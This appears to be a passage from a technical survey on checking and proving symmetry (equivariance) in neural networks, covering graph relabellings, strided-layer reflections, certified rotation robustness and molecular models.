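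For designers who want active symmetry, Pearce-Crump and Knottenbelt (2023), in *Graph Automorphism Group Equivariant Neural Networks*, construct linear layers that are equivariant to a graph's automorphisms but not necessarily to other permutations. On the path 1–2–3, a linear layer that takes and returns one number per node has nine weights. Equivariance under the swap of the two ends leaves five independent weights, while equivariance under all six permutations leaves two. The extra freedom lets the layer treat the middle node differently from the ends.

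Huang and colleagues tested their networks on filling in missing parts of images, predicting traffic and estimating human poses. The networks generalised best when they were equivariant to a group larger than the graph's automorphism group but smaller than the group of all permutations. Huang and colleagues obtained such groups by clustering the nodes and using the symmetries of the resulting coarser graph. Since these symmetries are only approximate, a test of such a network's equivariance must use the group the designer chose.

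*Equivariant Machine Learning on Graphs with Nonlinear Spectral Filters* (2024) uses all length-preserving linear maps that commute with a matrix describing the graph, such as its adjacency matrix, and not just permutations. These maps can mix the values of different nodes, so even a graph whose only automorphism is the identity has such maps besides the identity.

### How many relabellings are automorphisms

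Zachary's Karate Club, a standard test graph, records friendships among 34 members of a university karate club. The edge list in docs.rs' *Zachary's Karate Club*, a page on a documentation site for software libraries, has 78 friendships and numbers the members from 0 to 33. Its automorphisms can be counted by hand:

- Members 14, 15, 18, 20 and 22 all have the same two friends, 32 and 33, so they can trade places in 5! = 120 ways.
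- Members 17 and 21 both have only 0 and 1 as friends, which gives 2 possibilities.
- Exchanging 4 with 10 and, at the same time, 5 with 6 also preserves every friendship, which gives another 2.

Every automorphism fixes the remaining members, because any two of them differ in how many friends they have or in who those friends are. The graph therefore has 120 × 2 × 2 = 480 automorphisms among 34! relabellings, so a random permutation has a chance of about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁶ of being one.

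*Similarity-Guided Optimization Strategies for Approximate Network Symmetry Detection* (2026) reports exact counts for the largest connected parts of three other networks. The last column of the table gives n! for comparison.

| Network | Nodes | Automorphisms | All relabellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karate Club | 34 | 480 | 3 × 10³⁸ |
| Collaborations of jazz bands | 198 | 128 | 2 × 10³⁷⁰ |
| Protein interactions | 161 | 7 × 10³⁴ | 8 × 10²⁸⁶ |
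| Co-authors in network science | 379 | 6 × 10⁴¹ | 2 × 10⁸¹⁴ |

Many of these automorphisms only exchange twins, which are nodes with the same neighbours. In the jazz network, all 128 do. Swapping one pair of twins there leaves 196 of the 198 nodes in place.

Huang and colleagues say that real-world graphs tend to be asymmetric, but Ball and Geyer-Schulz, in *The Impact of Graph Symmetry on Clustering*, report that over 70% of 1,699 graphs had some symmetry. The disagreement may be only apparent, because a graph with one pair of twin nodes counts as symmetric even if no symmetry moves any other node. In either case, a claim about all permutations of a fixed graph is wrong for nearly every permutation.

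### The Karate Club test

Duan and colleagues tested a GCN with two graph layers and 16 hidden channels on the 34-node Karate Club graph. Each node's features were its number of neighbours, the share of pairs of those neighbours that are connected to each other, and its entries in four eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian matrix. They relabelled the nodes at random 50 times, recomputing the normalised adjacency matrix each time, and the mean error was 6.80 × 10⁻¹⁵.

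Because the experiment recomputed the adjacency matrix, it tested the correct property, F(PX, PAPᵀ) = PF(X, A), and not the fixed-graph claim in the same paper. The measured errors support this reading, since a network that used the edges would almost certainly have shown large errors if the graph had stayed fixed. A random permutation is almost never an automorphism of the graph.

The proof for message passing is much stronger than the test, because it covers every graph and every choice of weights, while the test covers only a sample of permutations on one graph. The test adds evidence that the program implements the design correctly.

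Duan and colleagues compiled the network into piecewise-linear form and compared this copy with the original on 100 inputs, where the two differed by up to 3.77 × 10⁻⁶, which is typical of 32-bit arithmetic. The equivariance errors are hundreds of millions of times smaller, so the relabelling test probably ran on the compiled copy in 64-bit arithmetic rather than on the original. If the copy is equally accurate on the relabelled inputs, the original network's equivariance error there is at most about 8 × 10⁻⁶.

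### Why one labelled graph is not enough

For a list of items, equivariance to swaps of adjacent items implies equivariance to every permutation, provided the domain is closed under the swaps. In a graph network, the input includes the edges, so a domain with a single adjacency matrix is usually not closed. To combine two swaps S and T, the argument needs

F(STX, STATᵀSᵀ) = SF(TX, TATᵀ)

This is equivariance to S on the relabelled graph TATᵀ. A check of S on the original graph A does not cover it.

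A faulty program for three-node paths might keep the feature of the lower-numbered end node and output 0 at the other two nodes. On the path 1–2–3, it would keep node 1's feature.

| Relabelling of 1–2–3 | New numbers of the old end nodes 1 and 3 | Feature kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | Old node 1 | Pass |
| Swap 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 | Old node 1 | Pass |
| Swap 1 and 3 | 3 and 1 | Old node 3 | Fail |

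The program passes the first two swaps for every X but fails the third, even though the first two generate all six permutations. Testing the first two swaps on each of the path's three labelled versions would expose the fault. For example, when node 1 is in the middle, swapping nodes 2 and 3 exchanges the ends.

The number of labelled versions of a graph is n! divided by its number of automorphisms. For the Karate Club graph this is about 6 × 10³⁵, and each version would need its own 33 checks.

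For sum aggregation, a checker could instead treat every possible edge as a variable equal to 0 or 1. The layer then multiplies edge variables by features, and a mixed-integer encoding can represent each product exactly if the feature has known bounds. The domain of all 34-node graphs is closed under relabelling, so checking 33 swaps of node labels is enough to cover every permutation. However, the graph alone contributes 561 binary variables, so proving equivariance from the layers is much easier when the layers allow it.

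### What breaks equivariance in practice

A layer is not equivariant if its output depends on the order in which the computer stores a node's neighbours. Suppose a layer keeps a running value, starting from 0, and for each neighbour halves that value and adds the neighbour's feature. Neighbours with features 2 and 6 give 7 in that order and 5 in the reverse order. A fully connected layer applied to the list of all node features has the same problem, because it has separate weights for each position in the list.

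#### Node identifiers

Identifiers cause a subtler problem. Designers sometimes add them because ordinary message passing cannot distinguish certain graphs. For example, if every node has the feature 1, each node in a ring of six or in a pair of separate triangles has two neighbours with feature 1, so every layer gives the same values on both graphs. Hume and colleagues describe this as an unintended symmetry. Message passing is invariant to relabelling and also to replacing a graph with one that the Weisfeiler–Lehman test cannot distinguish from it. The test repeatedly recolours each node according to its neighbours' colours.

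Random features almost always give every node a unique identifier, which removes this limitation. In *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?*, Soeteman, Benedikt and colleagues (2026) point out that the resulting network is invariant only in expectation, or on average over the random features, so two runs on the same graph can give different outputs. They also describe a network that subtracts the smallest identifier among a node's neighbours of one kind from the largest among its neighbours of another kind. Assigning new identifiers can change the sign of the result.

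A test may miss this dependence. If the identifiers are a column of X, relabelling moves them along with the nodes, and a message-passing network passes the test exactly. The test fails only if the software creates new identifiers from the new row numbers. A tester should therefore relabel the raw graph and rerun the whole pipeline, including the steps that compute features.

A network can use identifiers and still be invariant. Soeteman and colleagues call a network key-invariant if its answer is the same for every assignment of unique identifiers. They prove that some key-invariant networks can recognise any given connected graph, which ordinary message passing cannot do.

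#### Neighbour sampling

On large graphs, software often saves time by aggregating only a random sample of each node's neighbours. If the neighbours' features are 1, 2, 3 and 6, the full mean is 3, but the mean of two sampled neighbours can be as low as 1.5 or as high as 4.5. Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable but not equivariant, because the same random numbers can give a different sample of neighbours after relabelling. If every subset of a given size is equally likely, the distribution of outputs is still equivariant. A tester can check the layers themselves by using all neighbours or by relabelling the sample together with the graph.

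#### Laplacian eigenvectors

The eigenvectors of the Laplacian matrix D − A provide features that describe a node's position in the graph. If v satisfies (D − A)v = λv for some number λ, −v does too, so the eigenvector's sign is arbitrary. Soeteman and colleagues note that such positional features need not be invariant when the graph is relabelled.

On the path 1–2–3, one eigenvector is (1, 0, −1), with λ = 1. Swapping the two ends leaves the adjacency matrix unchanged, so a deterministic program returns the same vector, but equivariance requires (−1, 0, 1). No rule for choosing the sign can fix this, because its input is the same matrix both times.

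When several independent eigenvectors share a λ, the program can also choose any basis for the space they span. Twins often cause such shared values. In the Karate Club graph, the vector with 1 at member 14, −1 at member 15 and 0 elsewhere is an eigenvector with λ = 2. The seven twins give five independent eigenvectors with λ = 2.

A network can remove the sign ambiguity of a single eigenvector by processing v and −v with the same function and adding the results. When several eigenvectors share an eigenvalue λ, the network needs a function that gives the same result for every choice of basis for their eigenspace. Duan and colleagues used four eigenvectors as features but mention recomputing only the adjacency matrix after relabelling the nodes. If they reordered the entries of the old eigenvectors to match the new labels, their test did not cover the ambiguity in the choice of eigenvectors.

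#### The order of floating-point sums

Relabelling can change the order in which a program adds up a node's neighbours, and therefore the rounding. The effect is usually tiny, as in the Karate Club test, but cancellation can make it large. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 10⁸, 1 and −10⁸ in that order gives 0, because the 1 is too small to change 10⁸, while adding 10⁸, −10⁸ and then 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may also change the order from run to run, so a tester should first run the network several times without relabelling to measure this variation. Maximum aggregation avoids the problem because choosing the largest number involves no rounding.

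### Cutting a graph into pieces

A graph has no border of its own, but software may process a large graph in pieces, and nodes near a cut then lose part of their neighbourhood, as pixels do at the edge of a tile. In a network with L layers, a node's output is the same as on the whole graph if the piece contains every node within L hops (edges) of it and all the edges between those nodes.

Suppose a chain has ten nodes, all with feature 1, and a network has two layers that each sum the features of a node's neighbours. The outputs for the first five nodes are 2, 3, 4, 4, 4. If the software cuts the chain after node 5 and processes the first half alone, the outputs are 2, 3, 4, 3, 2. The outputs for nodes 4 and 5 are wrong because both depend on node 6, which is within two hops of each but missing from the piece. Adding nodes 6 and 7 to the piece as a halo makes the first five outputs exact.

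Degree normalisation can require a wider halo. In a GCN, a neighbour's contribution also depends on the neighbour's degree, so an L-layer network needs the correct degrees of nodes L hops away. If the software recalculates degrees within each piece, the piece must include every node within L + 1 hops. Storing the degrees of the full graph avoids the extra hop.

The halo can also grow much faster than in an image. In the Karate Club graph, member 0's two-hop neighbourhood contains 26 of the 34 members, and the three-hop neighbourhood contains everyone. Suppose we split the club into two groups of 17, with members 0–8, 10–13, 16, 17, 19 and 21 in one group and the rest in the other. The split cuts only 11 of the 78 friendships but leaves few members with a complete neighbourhood.

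| Layers | Members with a complete neighbourhood |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21 of 34 |
| 2 | 1 of 34 |
| 3 | 0 of 34 |

With two layers, only member 16 is left. If the GCN recalculates degrees in each piece, even member 16 has no guarantee, because the cut separates member 0, two hops away, from a friend. The errors may still be small, as with deep image classifiers.

Cutting a graph into pieces can also break permutation equivariance. If the software assigns nodes to pieces by number, renumbering the nodes can change the pieces and therefore the outputs. If the network sums over the whole graph, no node in an incomplete piece is guaranteed to have the same output as it would in the full graph.

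### What a checker can decide

Proving that ordinary message passing is permutation equivariant requires no search, but answering other questions does, such as whether any graph can make a network produce a forbidden output, or whether a network's use of identifiers can affect its answer. How hard these questions are depends on which graphs are allowed.

If the graph is fixed and the network is piecewise linear, only the features vary, so branch and bound can in principle decide whether the network is equivariant. If the graph can also vary but has at most n nodes, there are finitely many graphs to check. For n = 34, there are 2⁵⁶¹, or about 10¹⁶⁹, labelled graphs with exactly 34 nodes.

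If graphs can be of any size, a general method may not exist. In *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) prove that no algorithm can always decide whether a network that classifies whole graphs can produce a given output. They show that such an algorithm would also solve Post's correspondence problem, which is known to be undecidable. The problem is to decide whether some sequence of tiles, each with one word on top and one below, spells the same text in both rows.

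They also prove that the question is decidable for networks that classify individual nodes if no node has more than d neighbours. The graph can still be arbitrarily large, but in an L-layer network a node's output depends only on nodes within L steps of it. For d = 3, that is at most 10 nodes with two layers and 3,070 with ten. These neighbourhoods have finitely many shapes, and for each shape the network is a piecewise-linear function of the features.

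Later work studies satisfiability, the more specific question of whether a network accepts at least one node in some allowed graph. Sälzer (2026) summarises the known cases and settles an open one in *Degree-bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation is NEXPTIME-hard*. In the table, truncated ReLU means min(1, max(0, z)), and quantised networks use numbers of limited precision throughout. Local sums run over a node's neighbours and global sums over all nodes.

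| Aggregation | Activation or arithmetic | Allowed graphs | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local sums | ReLU or truncated ReLU | At most d neighbours, any rational features | NEXP-complete |
| Local sums | Truncated ReLU | Any size, finitely many features | PSPACE-complete |
| Local sums | ReLU | Any size, finitely many features | Undecidable |
| Local and global sums in separate layers | Truncated ReLU | Any size, finitely many features | Decidable |
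| Local and global sums in the same layer | Truncated ReLU | Any size, finitely many features | Undecidable |
| Local sums | Quantised | Any size | PSPACE-complete |
| Local and global sums | Quantised | Any size | NEXP-complete |

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. NEXP contains those whose solutions it can check in exponential time, and the hardest of them, the NEXP-complete problems, provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) treats the case in the last row, and "highly intractable" in its title refers to this hardness.

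If there are finitely many starting features and the weights are rational, truncation limits a node to finitely many values between 0 and 1 at each layer. An ordinary ReLU has no upper limit, so a node with many neighbours can have an arbitrarily large value.

Sälzer's November 2026 result, which concerns the first row, shows that the problem is NEXP-hard even when each node has at most three neighbours. The proof, whose central idea came from the AI model GPT-6 Astra, turns a computation with exponentially many steps into a binary tree. Each tree node stores the start and end of one stretch of the computation as fractions, whose digits can encode arbitrarily long texts. The network checks that neighbouring stretches fit together and passes any error up to the root. If the features come from a fixed finite list, they cannot store texts this way, and the degree-bounded problem needs only polynomial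 memory.

The separate-layer case covers a common design in which local layers come first and one global sum at the end summarises the graph. Benedikt, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove the separate-layer case decidable in *Deciding two-variable logic with global and local Presburger quantification*. They translate the network into a logic that can compare numbers of neighbours, or numbers of nodes in the whole graph, but cannot mix the two in one comparison. An algorithm can therefore also decide whether two such networks agree on every graph. The paper does not give tight bounds on how long this could take.

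Soeteman and colleagues prove that key-invariance is also undecidable for networks with maximum aggregation and piecewise-linear functions that may be discontinuous. It is undecidable for sum aggregation with ReLU as well, because satisfiability is undecidable for those networks and can be reduced to key-invariance. Given any network M, we can add a part whose output depends on identifiers only when M accepts a node. The combined network is key-invariant exactly when M accepts nothing, so a test for key-invariance would also decide satisfiability. Whether key-invariance is decidable for maximum aggregation with ordinary ReLU networks is still open.

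## Rotations, reflections and other transformations of an image grid

A quarter-turn of a square image moves every pixel exactly onto a pixel position. After a turn of 30°, most pixels land between positions, so software has to compute new values from neighbouring pixels. A network can be exactly equivariant to quarter-turns, but for other angles a checker usually has to allow some error, and part of the measured error comes from rotating the images for the test.

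### Exact and interpolated transformations

Eight rotations and reflections map a square pixel grid onto itself: the identity, rotations by 90°, 180° and 270°, and four reflections. A rectangle with unequal sides keeps only the identity, the 180° rotation and two reflections, although a 90° rotation can still act as a partial symmetry on part of it. Because these transformations permute pixels, a checker can treat them like swaps or circular shifts. Combining a 90° rotation and one reflection generates all eight, using at most three steps for each. If the input domain is closed under these transformations, a tolerance of ε for both generators therefore guarantees a tolerance of 3ε for the whole group. Checking the seven non-identity transformations separately keeps the tolerance at ε.

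Other angles, fractional shifts and changes of scale require interpolation. To fill an output pixel, the software applies the inverse transformation to its position and finds the corresponding point in the original image. If this point lies a fraction a of the way from row i to row i + 1, and a fraction b of the way from column j to column j + 1, bilinear interpolation gives

(1 − a)(1 − b)·x(i, j) + (1 − a)b·x(i, j+1) + a(1 − b)·x(i+1, j) + ab·x(i+1, j+1)

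*TSS* (2020), a paper on certifying classifiers, uses this definition and sets every point outside the image to 0. The weights are constant at a fixed angle, so T is still a matrix and the exact branch-and-bound search still works. But T now blurs the image, and rotating the image back does not remove the blur.

Interpolated rotations do not compose exactly, so the generator argument fails for them. Suppose a 5×5 image is black except for one pixel of value 1, just to the right of the centre. Turning it anticlockwise by 45° spreads this value over three pixels: 0.59 diagonally up and to the right of the centre, and 0.21 each directly above and directly to the right. A second 45° turn should complete a quarter-turn and put a 1 directly above the centre, but interpolation puts only 0.38 there. Similarly, a proof for 1° turns, applied 45 times, covers an image that the software has blurred 45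 times, which differs from the result of a single 45° turn.

The same blur can make an exactly equivariant network appear to fail a test. A common test rotates the input, runs the network, rotates the output back and compares it with F(x). The identity network, which returns its input unchanged, is exactly equivariant. But rotating the example image by 45° and back leaves the bright pixel with only 0.38 of its value, so the measured defect is 0.62. Comparing F(Tx) with T′F(x) directly avoids this error, but nonlinear layers still respond differently to blurred and sharp values.

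Running the identity network through the same test shows how much error interpolation can cause. Subtracting this figure from the network's defect is unreliable, because the network may amplify or suppress the blur. The error also depends on the image. Away from the border, bilinear interpolation reproduces an even brightness gradient exactly, while the error is largest at isolated bright pixels and sharp edges. Quarter-turns are a cleaner control because they need no interpolation.

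Rotating an image also leaves black triangles in its corners, which can reveal the angle. Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert's *Using and Abusing Equivariance* therefore blacks out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image, during both training and testing. This keeps 79% of the area.

### When a strided layer respects a reflection

Even an exact reflection can fail in a layer with a stride, because the layer starts counting positions from one side. Take a row of n pixels with p padded values at each end, and number the N = n + 2p positions from 0. With kernel size k and stride s, output j reads the k positions starting at sj. Reflection sends position v to N − 1 − v, so the reflected window starts at

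N − k − sj

For equivariance, this must be the window of the output at the mirrored place. That window starts at

s⌊(N − k)/s⌋ − sj

The two are equal exactly when s divides N − k, so the condition is

(n + 2p − k) mod s = 0

If the remainder is r instead, the windows stop r positions short of the right end, and reflecting the row moves this gap to the left end.

The smallest example has k = 1, s = 2 and no padding, so the layer keeps every second pixel.

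| | n = 4 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Row | 3, 1, 4, 2 | 3, 1, 4, 2, 5 |
| Output | 3, 4 | 3, 4, 5 |
| Output for the reflected row | 2, 1 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Reflected output | 4, 3 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Remainder | 1 | 0 |

With four pixels, the layer reads entirely different pixels after the reflection. With five, it reads the same ones in the opposite order.

The condition also covers quarter-turns of a square image, because a quarter-turn is an exchange of rows and columns followed by a reflection. The exchange maps windows to windows if the kernel is square and both strides are equal. Edixhoven and colleagues show equivariance failing for 2×2 max pooling with stride 2 on a 5×5 grid of the numbers 0 to 24. The pooled values are 6, 8, 16 and 18 before a quarter-turn and 21, 11, 23 and 13 after it.

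A layer with matching windows is equivariant only if its weights are also compatible with the symmetry. Max pooling and group convolution meet this condition by design, but an ordinary convolution meets it only if its kernel is symmetric. A layer with mismatched windows can still be equivariant for special weights, such as all zeros.

Edixhoven and colleagues state the condition as (n − k) mod s = 0, without the padding. For stride 2 this makes no difference because 2p is even, but for stride 3 it can give the wrong answer. With n = 6, k = 3 and p = 1, their formula gives a remainder of 0, but the correct remainder is 2. *Attentive Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2020) reported the effect earlier, for 3×3 filters on images of even width. Its rule depends only on the stride and the input size, so it does not predict the failure on the 5×5 grid.

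For a 3×3 layer with stride 2 and padding 1, a width of 224 gives 224 + 2 − 3 = 223, which is odd, so the layer fails the condition. A width of 225 gives 224, so the layer passes. In a deep network, every strided layer must satisfy the condition at its own input width. The results for the published layers of two standard classifiers are below.

| Network | Widths entering the five strided layers | Result |
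|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 224 pixels | 224, 112, 56, 28, 14 | All five fail |
| ResNet-18, 225 pixels | 225, 113, 57, 29, 15 | All five pass |
| VGG-16, 224 pixels | 224, 112, 56, 28, 14 | All five pass |

VGG-16 passes at 224 pixels because it shrinks its feature maps with 2×2 pooling, and an even kernel suits an even width.

### How networks use the mismatch

Edixhoven and colleagues tested whether a network would learn to exploit a mismatch of this kind. They built a small network from one group-convolution layer with a 3×3 kernel, stride 2 and padding 1, followed by pooling that should have made it invariant to 90° rotations. They trained it to distinguish an image from a copy rotated by 90°. The network learned to do this perfectly with 32×32-pixel images but could not with 33×33-pixel images.

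Larger networks became less equivariant without any such instruction. The researchers trained a rotation-equivariant ResNet-18 on ImageNet at 224 pixels, and the error in its last stage ended higher than it had been with random weights. The same happened on PatchCamelyon, a set of tissue images in which orientation carries no meaning. (Their error formula divides the Euclidean length of the defect by the number of outputs, so it shrinks as a feature map grows. It can show a rise at one layer over time, but it is a poor way to compare layers of different sizes.)

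To measure the practical effect, they chose input sizes that made networks either exactly or only approximately equivariant. They tested each network on the original test images and then on those images rotated to all four quarter-turn positions.

| Dataset | Exact, both tests | Approximate, original | Approximate, turned | Ordinary, original | Ordinary, turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 94.8% | 79.2% | 93.2% | 52.7% |
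| CIFAR-100 | 72.3% | 75.0% | 58.8% | 70.1% | 38.6% |
| ImageNet | 72.6% | 72.5% | 60.0% | 70.0% | 48.1% |
| Flowers102 | 86.7% | 86.3% | 83.3% | 82.2% | 68.8% |
| PatchCamelyon | 87.4% | 87.5% | 86.7% | 85.4% | 82.4% |

An exactly invariant network must score the same on both tests. The approximate networks lost up to 16 percentage points on rotated images, although they used the same kind of equivariant layers. Losses were small on flower and tissue images, where the training set already contains many orientations.

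Breaking the symmetry sometimes helped on upright images. For handwritten digits, an exactly equivariant network with 28-pixel inputs scored 97.7%, while versions with 27- and 29-pixel inputs scored 98.5% and 98.4%. Accuracy was higher with both smaller and larger inputs, so input size is unlikely to be the reason. Edixhoven's earlier master's thesis suggests that exact invariance makes a 6 harder to distinguish from a 9. The size of the benefit on photographs is less certain, because the thesis reports 94.4% for the exactly equivariant network on CIFAR-10, which would reduce the approximately equivariant network's advantage from 1.4 points to 0.4.

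Changing the input size is the easiest remedy. *Group Equivariant Subsampling* (2021) instead lets the input determine which positions a layer keeps, much like adaptive polyphase sampling, and extends this approach from shifts to other groups of transformations.

### Covering every angle in a range

Testing a rotation at 1°, 2° and 3° leaves the angles between them unchecked. To close the gaps, a checker needs a limit on how fast the defect can change. Let h(θ) be the largest coordinate of the defect at angle θ, in absolute value, and suppose it changes by at most L per degree. If the checker tests angles Δ degrees apart, including both ends of the range, no angle is more than Δ/2 from a tested one. Therefore

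h(θ) ≤ maxᵢ h(θᵢ) + LΔ/2 for every θ in the range

Suppose the angles range from 0° to 10°, the largest defect at the tested angles is 0.03, and the defect changes by at most L = 0.04 per degree. Testing every half-degree puts every angle within 0.25° of a tested one, which proves a bound of 0.03 + 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.04. If the tolerance is 0.05, a spacing of 1° is enough and requires 11 tests instead of 21. Running the network at each tested angle proves the bound for one image. To cover a whole domain of images, a verifier must bound the defect over the domain at each tested angle, and L must hold throughout the domain.

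The number L, called a Lipschitz constant, has to be a proven upper limit, not an estimate from samples. A pixel 10 positions from the centre moves 0.17 positions per degree, which can change its interpolated value by up to 0.25. A deep network combines thousands of such changes, and multiplying the worst cases of all its layers usually gives an L far above the true rate. If every point outside the image border counts as 0, a bright pixel can drop to 0 at a single angle, and no finite L exists.

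### Certified geometric robustness

DeepG, which Balunović and colleagues published in 2019, applies the grid argument to each pixel instead of the network's output. The value of one pixel depends on the angle in a known way, so its Lipschitz constant is much easier to calculate. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe the method in three steps:

1. Sample some angles and fit one straight line below the pixel's values and another above them.
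2. Calculate how fast the gap between the pixel's value and each line can change.
3. Divide the range into short intervals and move each line outwards far enough to be valid between the samples.

For the lower line, let r(θ) be the pixel's value minus the line's value at θ. By the rule from the previous section, r is at least its midpoint value minus Lw/2 on an interval of width w. A verifier then takes the two lines for every pixel and tries to prove that the correct class has the highest score for every image whose pixel values all lie between their lines.

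Later methods make different trade-offs between speed and precision. Semantify-NN (2020) approximates the sines, cosines and other operations in a rotation one by one, which produces loose bounds. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) presents FGV, a verifier that uses simple intervals. It runs 60 to 42,600 times faster than earlier tools, fast enough to use certification during training. PWL, from *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024), uses several line segments per pixel to follow a curved path more closely. Super-DeepG, by Cohen and colleagues, replaces DeepG's repeated searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once.

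The table gives the share of test images for which each tool proved that the class stays correct under every rotation in the range.

| Tool | Images and range | Certified | Correct without rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG | Handwritten digits, ±30° | 98% | 98% |
| PWL | Handwritten digits, ±30° | 91% | 98% |
| Super-DeepG | Handwritten digits, ±30° | 98% | 98% |
| DeepG | CIFAR-10, ±10° | 65% | 74% |
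| FGV | CIFAR-10, ±10° | 23% | 74% |
| Super-DeepG | CIFAR-10, ±10° | 65% | 74% |
| FGV, on a network trained for it | CIFAR-10, ±10° | 63% | 80% |

These figures depend heavily on how finely a tool divides the range. Super-DeepG certified 86% of digit images with 6° intervals and 98% with 1° intervals. PWL certified 91% with 6° intervals, so PWL was more precise at equal width. Super-DeepG's main advantage is speed. It took 0.4 seconds per digit, while DeepG took 211. It also certified 18% of TinyImageNet images for rotations of ±5°, without special training of the network.

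Camera movements are harder to certify because they also change the perspective. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to flat scenes such as road signs and runways. For digits, the certified share was 76% when the camera could turn sideways by up to 1°, 25% at 5° and 0% at 10°. A classifier that detects whether a runway is visible was certified on only 1% of images for rotations of up to 1°. The certified share also depended on how the borders were filled. On CIFAR-10, for turns of up to 2.5°, it was 34% with black borders and 42% with borders that repeat or mirror the image.

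For traffic signs, the share was 0% for every movement tested. The paper concludes that these networks lack robustness, but a failed proof does not show that a class changes. The lines also include images that no camera movement could produce, and the verifier timed out on 178 cases.

Every rate above concerns the class margin, the lead of the correct class over the others. The methods based on pixel bounds could also bound an equivariance defect. For a single image x and a network that should be invariant, F(x) is a known list of scores, so a verifier that proves lower and upper bounds on each score of the rotated image has also bounded F(Tx) − F(x). If the output is a map, T′F(x) is a rotation of a known map, and the same procedure can bound each of its values by linear functions of the angle. The checker should use the same variable for the angle on both sides of the subtraction, or the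 bound will ignore the fact that both sides rotate by the same angle.

*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) is closer to the grid formula. Its tool, GeoRobust, treats the network's output as a function of a few numbers, such as angle, scale and shift, and applies to large ImageNet classifiers. A checker could search h(θ) the same way, but the result would be a proof only with a proven Lipschitz constant. Transformation-specific smoothing, the approach of *TSS*, is less suitable because, like other randomized smoothing, it certifies the smoothed classifier, and that certificate does not bound the defect of the original network.

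### Molecules and point clouds

A molecule has no pixel grid. Software rotates it by multiplying each atom's coordinates by a rotation matrix, which is exact apart from rounding, and two such rotations compose correctly. If Q is the rotation and R the list of positions, a model of atomic forces should satisfy

E(QR) = E(R) and F(QR) = QF(R)

where E is the energy and F the forces. Any difference beyond rounding error comes from the model.

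Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, measured both differences in 64 pretrained models, using random rotations of 13-atom clusters. They convert a difference d into a score exp(−d/λ), so a perfect model scores 1. Most models with built-in rotation symmetry scored above 0.98. The PET, Orb and AllScAIP models, which learn the symmetry from data, scored close to 0. The scale is so strict that, with λ = 0.001, any difference above about 0.008 gives a score that rounds to 0.000, so the score does not show how large these violations are. Rounding in 32-bit arithmetic also lowers some scores. Hänseroth and Dreßler call their tests certification, but the tests only sample random rotations and do not prove equivariance.

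Reflections need a separate test because some models are designed to be equivariant only to rotations. The model DPA-4-Pro scored 0.99 for rotations but 0.04 on a crystal whose mirror symmetry should make one component of the stress zero. Averaging the predictions for the crystal and its mirror image removes this error but doubles the computation.

A model with a low symmetry score can still be accurate. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) trained a PET model with 730 million parameters and no built-in rotation symmetry. On a test of finding stable materials, its F1 score, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, was 0.924, compared with 0.925 for the best model with built-in symmetry. PET had a slight advantage because its predictions were averaged over a grid of rotations, but Bigi and colleagues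 found that averaging mattered only for the predicted atomic positions.

They estimate that a model needs about 20,000 orientations to learn the symmetry, by dividing a sphere of radius 4 ångströms into patches 0.1 ångströms wide. This counts only the directions in which one atom can lie. Rotating the rest of the molecule about that direction multiplies the number by about 250, to 5 million. Trained models evidently need fewer, because they generalise between nearby orientations and the data contain similar groups of atoms at many angles. Shen and colleagues' models learned the symmetry early in training, whatever their size. They attribute this to a smoother training problem, with rotation symmetry being easier to learn than the chemistry.

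If the correct answers are exactly equivariant, the average defect is at most about twice the average error on rotated examples. In *Global Plane Waves From Local Gaussians* (2026), a model of electron density trained on random rotations had an error of 1.33% on rotated structures, so its average defect is at most about 2.7%. Directly measured defects can be much smaller. *Two for One* (2023) reports relative squared errors below 10⁻⁶ for models of five proteins, or differences of less than 0.1%.

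Small equivariance errors can still change a result when a calculation depends on perfect balance. No net force acts on titanium atoms in a body-centred cubic crystal, although the arrangement is unstable at low temperature. An exactly equivariant model leaves them there. Slight asymmetries in Bigi and colleagues' model pushed the crystal into a different, more stable structure. They then used the model to relax 256,963 crystals. With a strict tolerance of 0.01 ångströms for recognising symmetry, 70% kept their original symmetry, and with 0.1 ångströms, 88% did. Bigi and colleagues regard such changes as mostly harmless and sometimes useful, but software that selects its next step from the detected symmetry can go wrong.

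Averaging over rotations reduces the defect but can require many rotations. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) explains that averaging over a suitable finite set of rotations makes the symmetry exact for a model that is a polynomial in the coordinates. The size of this set grows at least with the cube of the polynomial's degree, so doubling the degree takes at least eight times as many rotations. With random rotations, the error falls inversely with the square root of their number, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many.

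Proving a tolerance for every rotation in space would take even more computation. Three numbers describe such a rotation, so a grid with a spacing of 1° needs about 15 million points, and the checker must also prove a Lipschitz constant for the model. If the model has built-in symmetry, a proof based on its layers covers all rotations at once.

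## Finding and reading counterexamples

A single counterexample, or witness, refutes an equivariance claim. Finding one can be hard because the violating inputs may fill only a tiny part of the domain.

### Three ways to search

The simplest search draws inputs and transformations at random. It needs no access to the weights, but it mostly finds common violations and can miss much larger ones. *Preserving gauge invariance in neural networks* (2021) studies networks for lattice physics, whose predictions should not change when the reference frame at each grid point changes. For ordinary convolutional networks, transformations optimised to change the prediction caused much larger errors than random ones. A network with the symmetry built in had only rounding-level errors under both.

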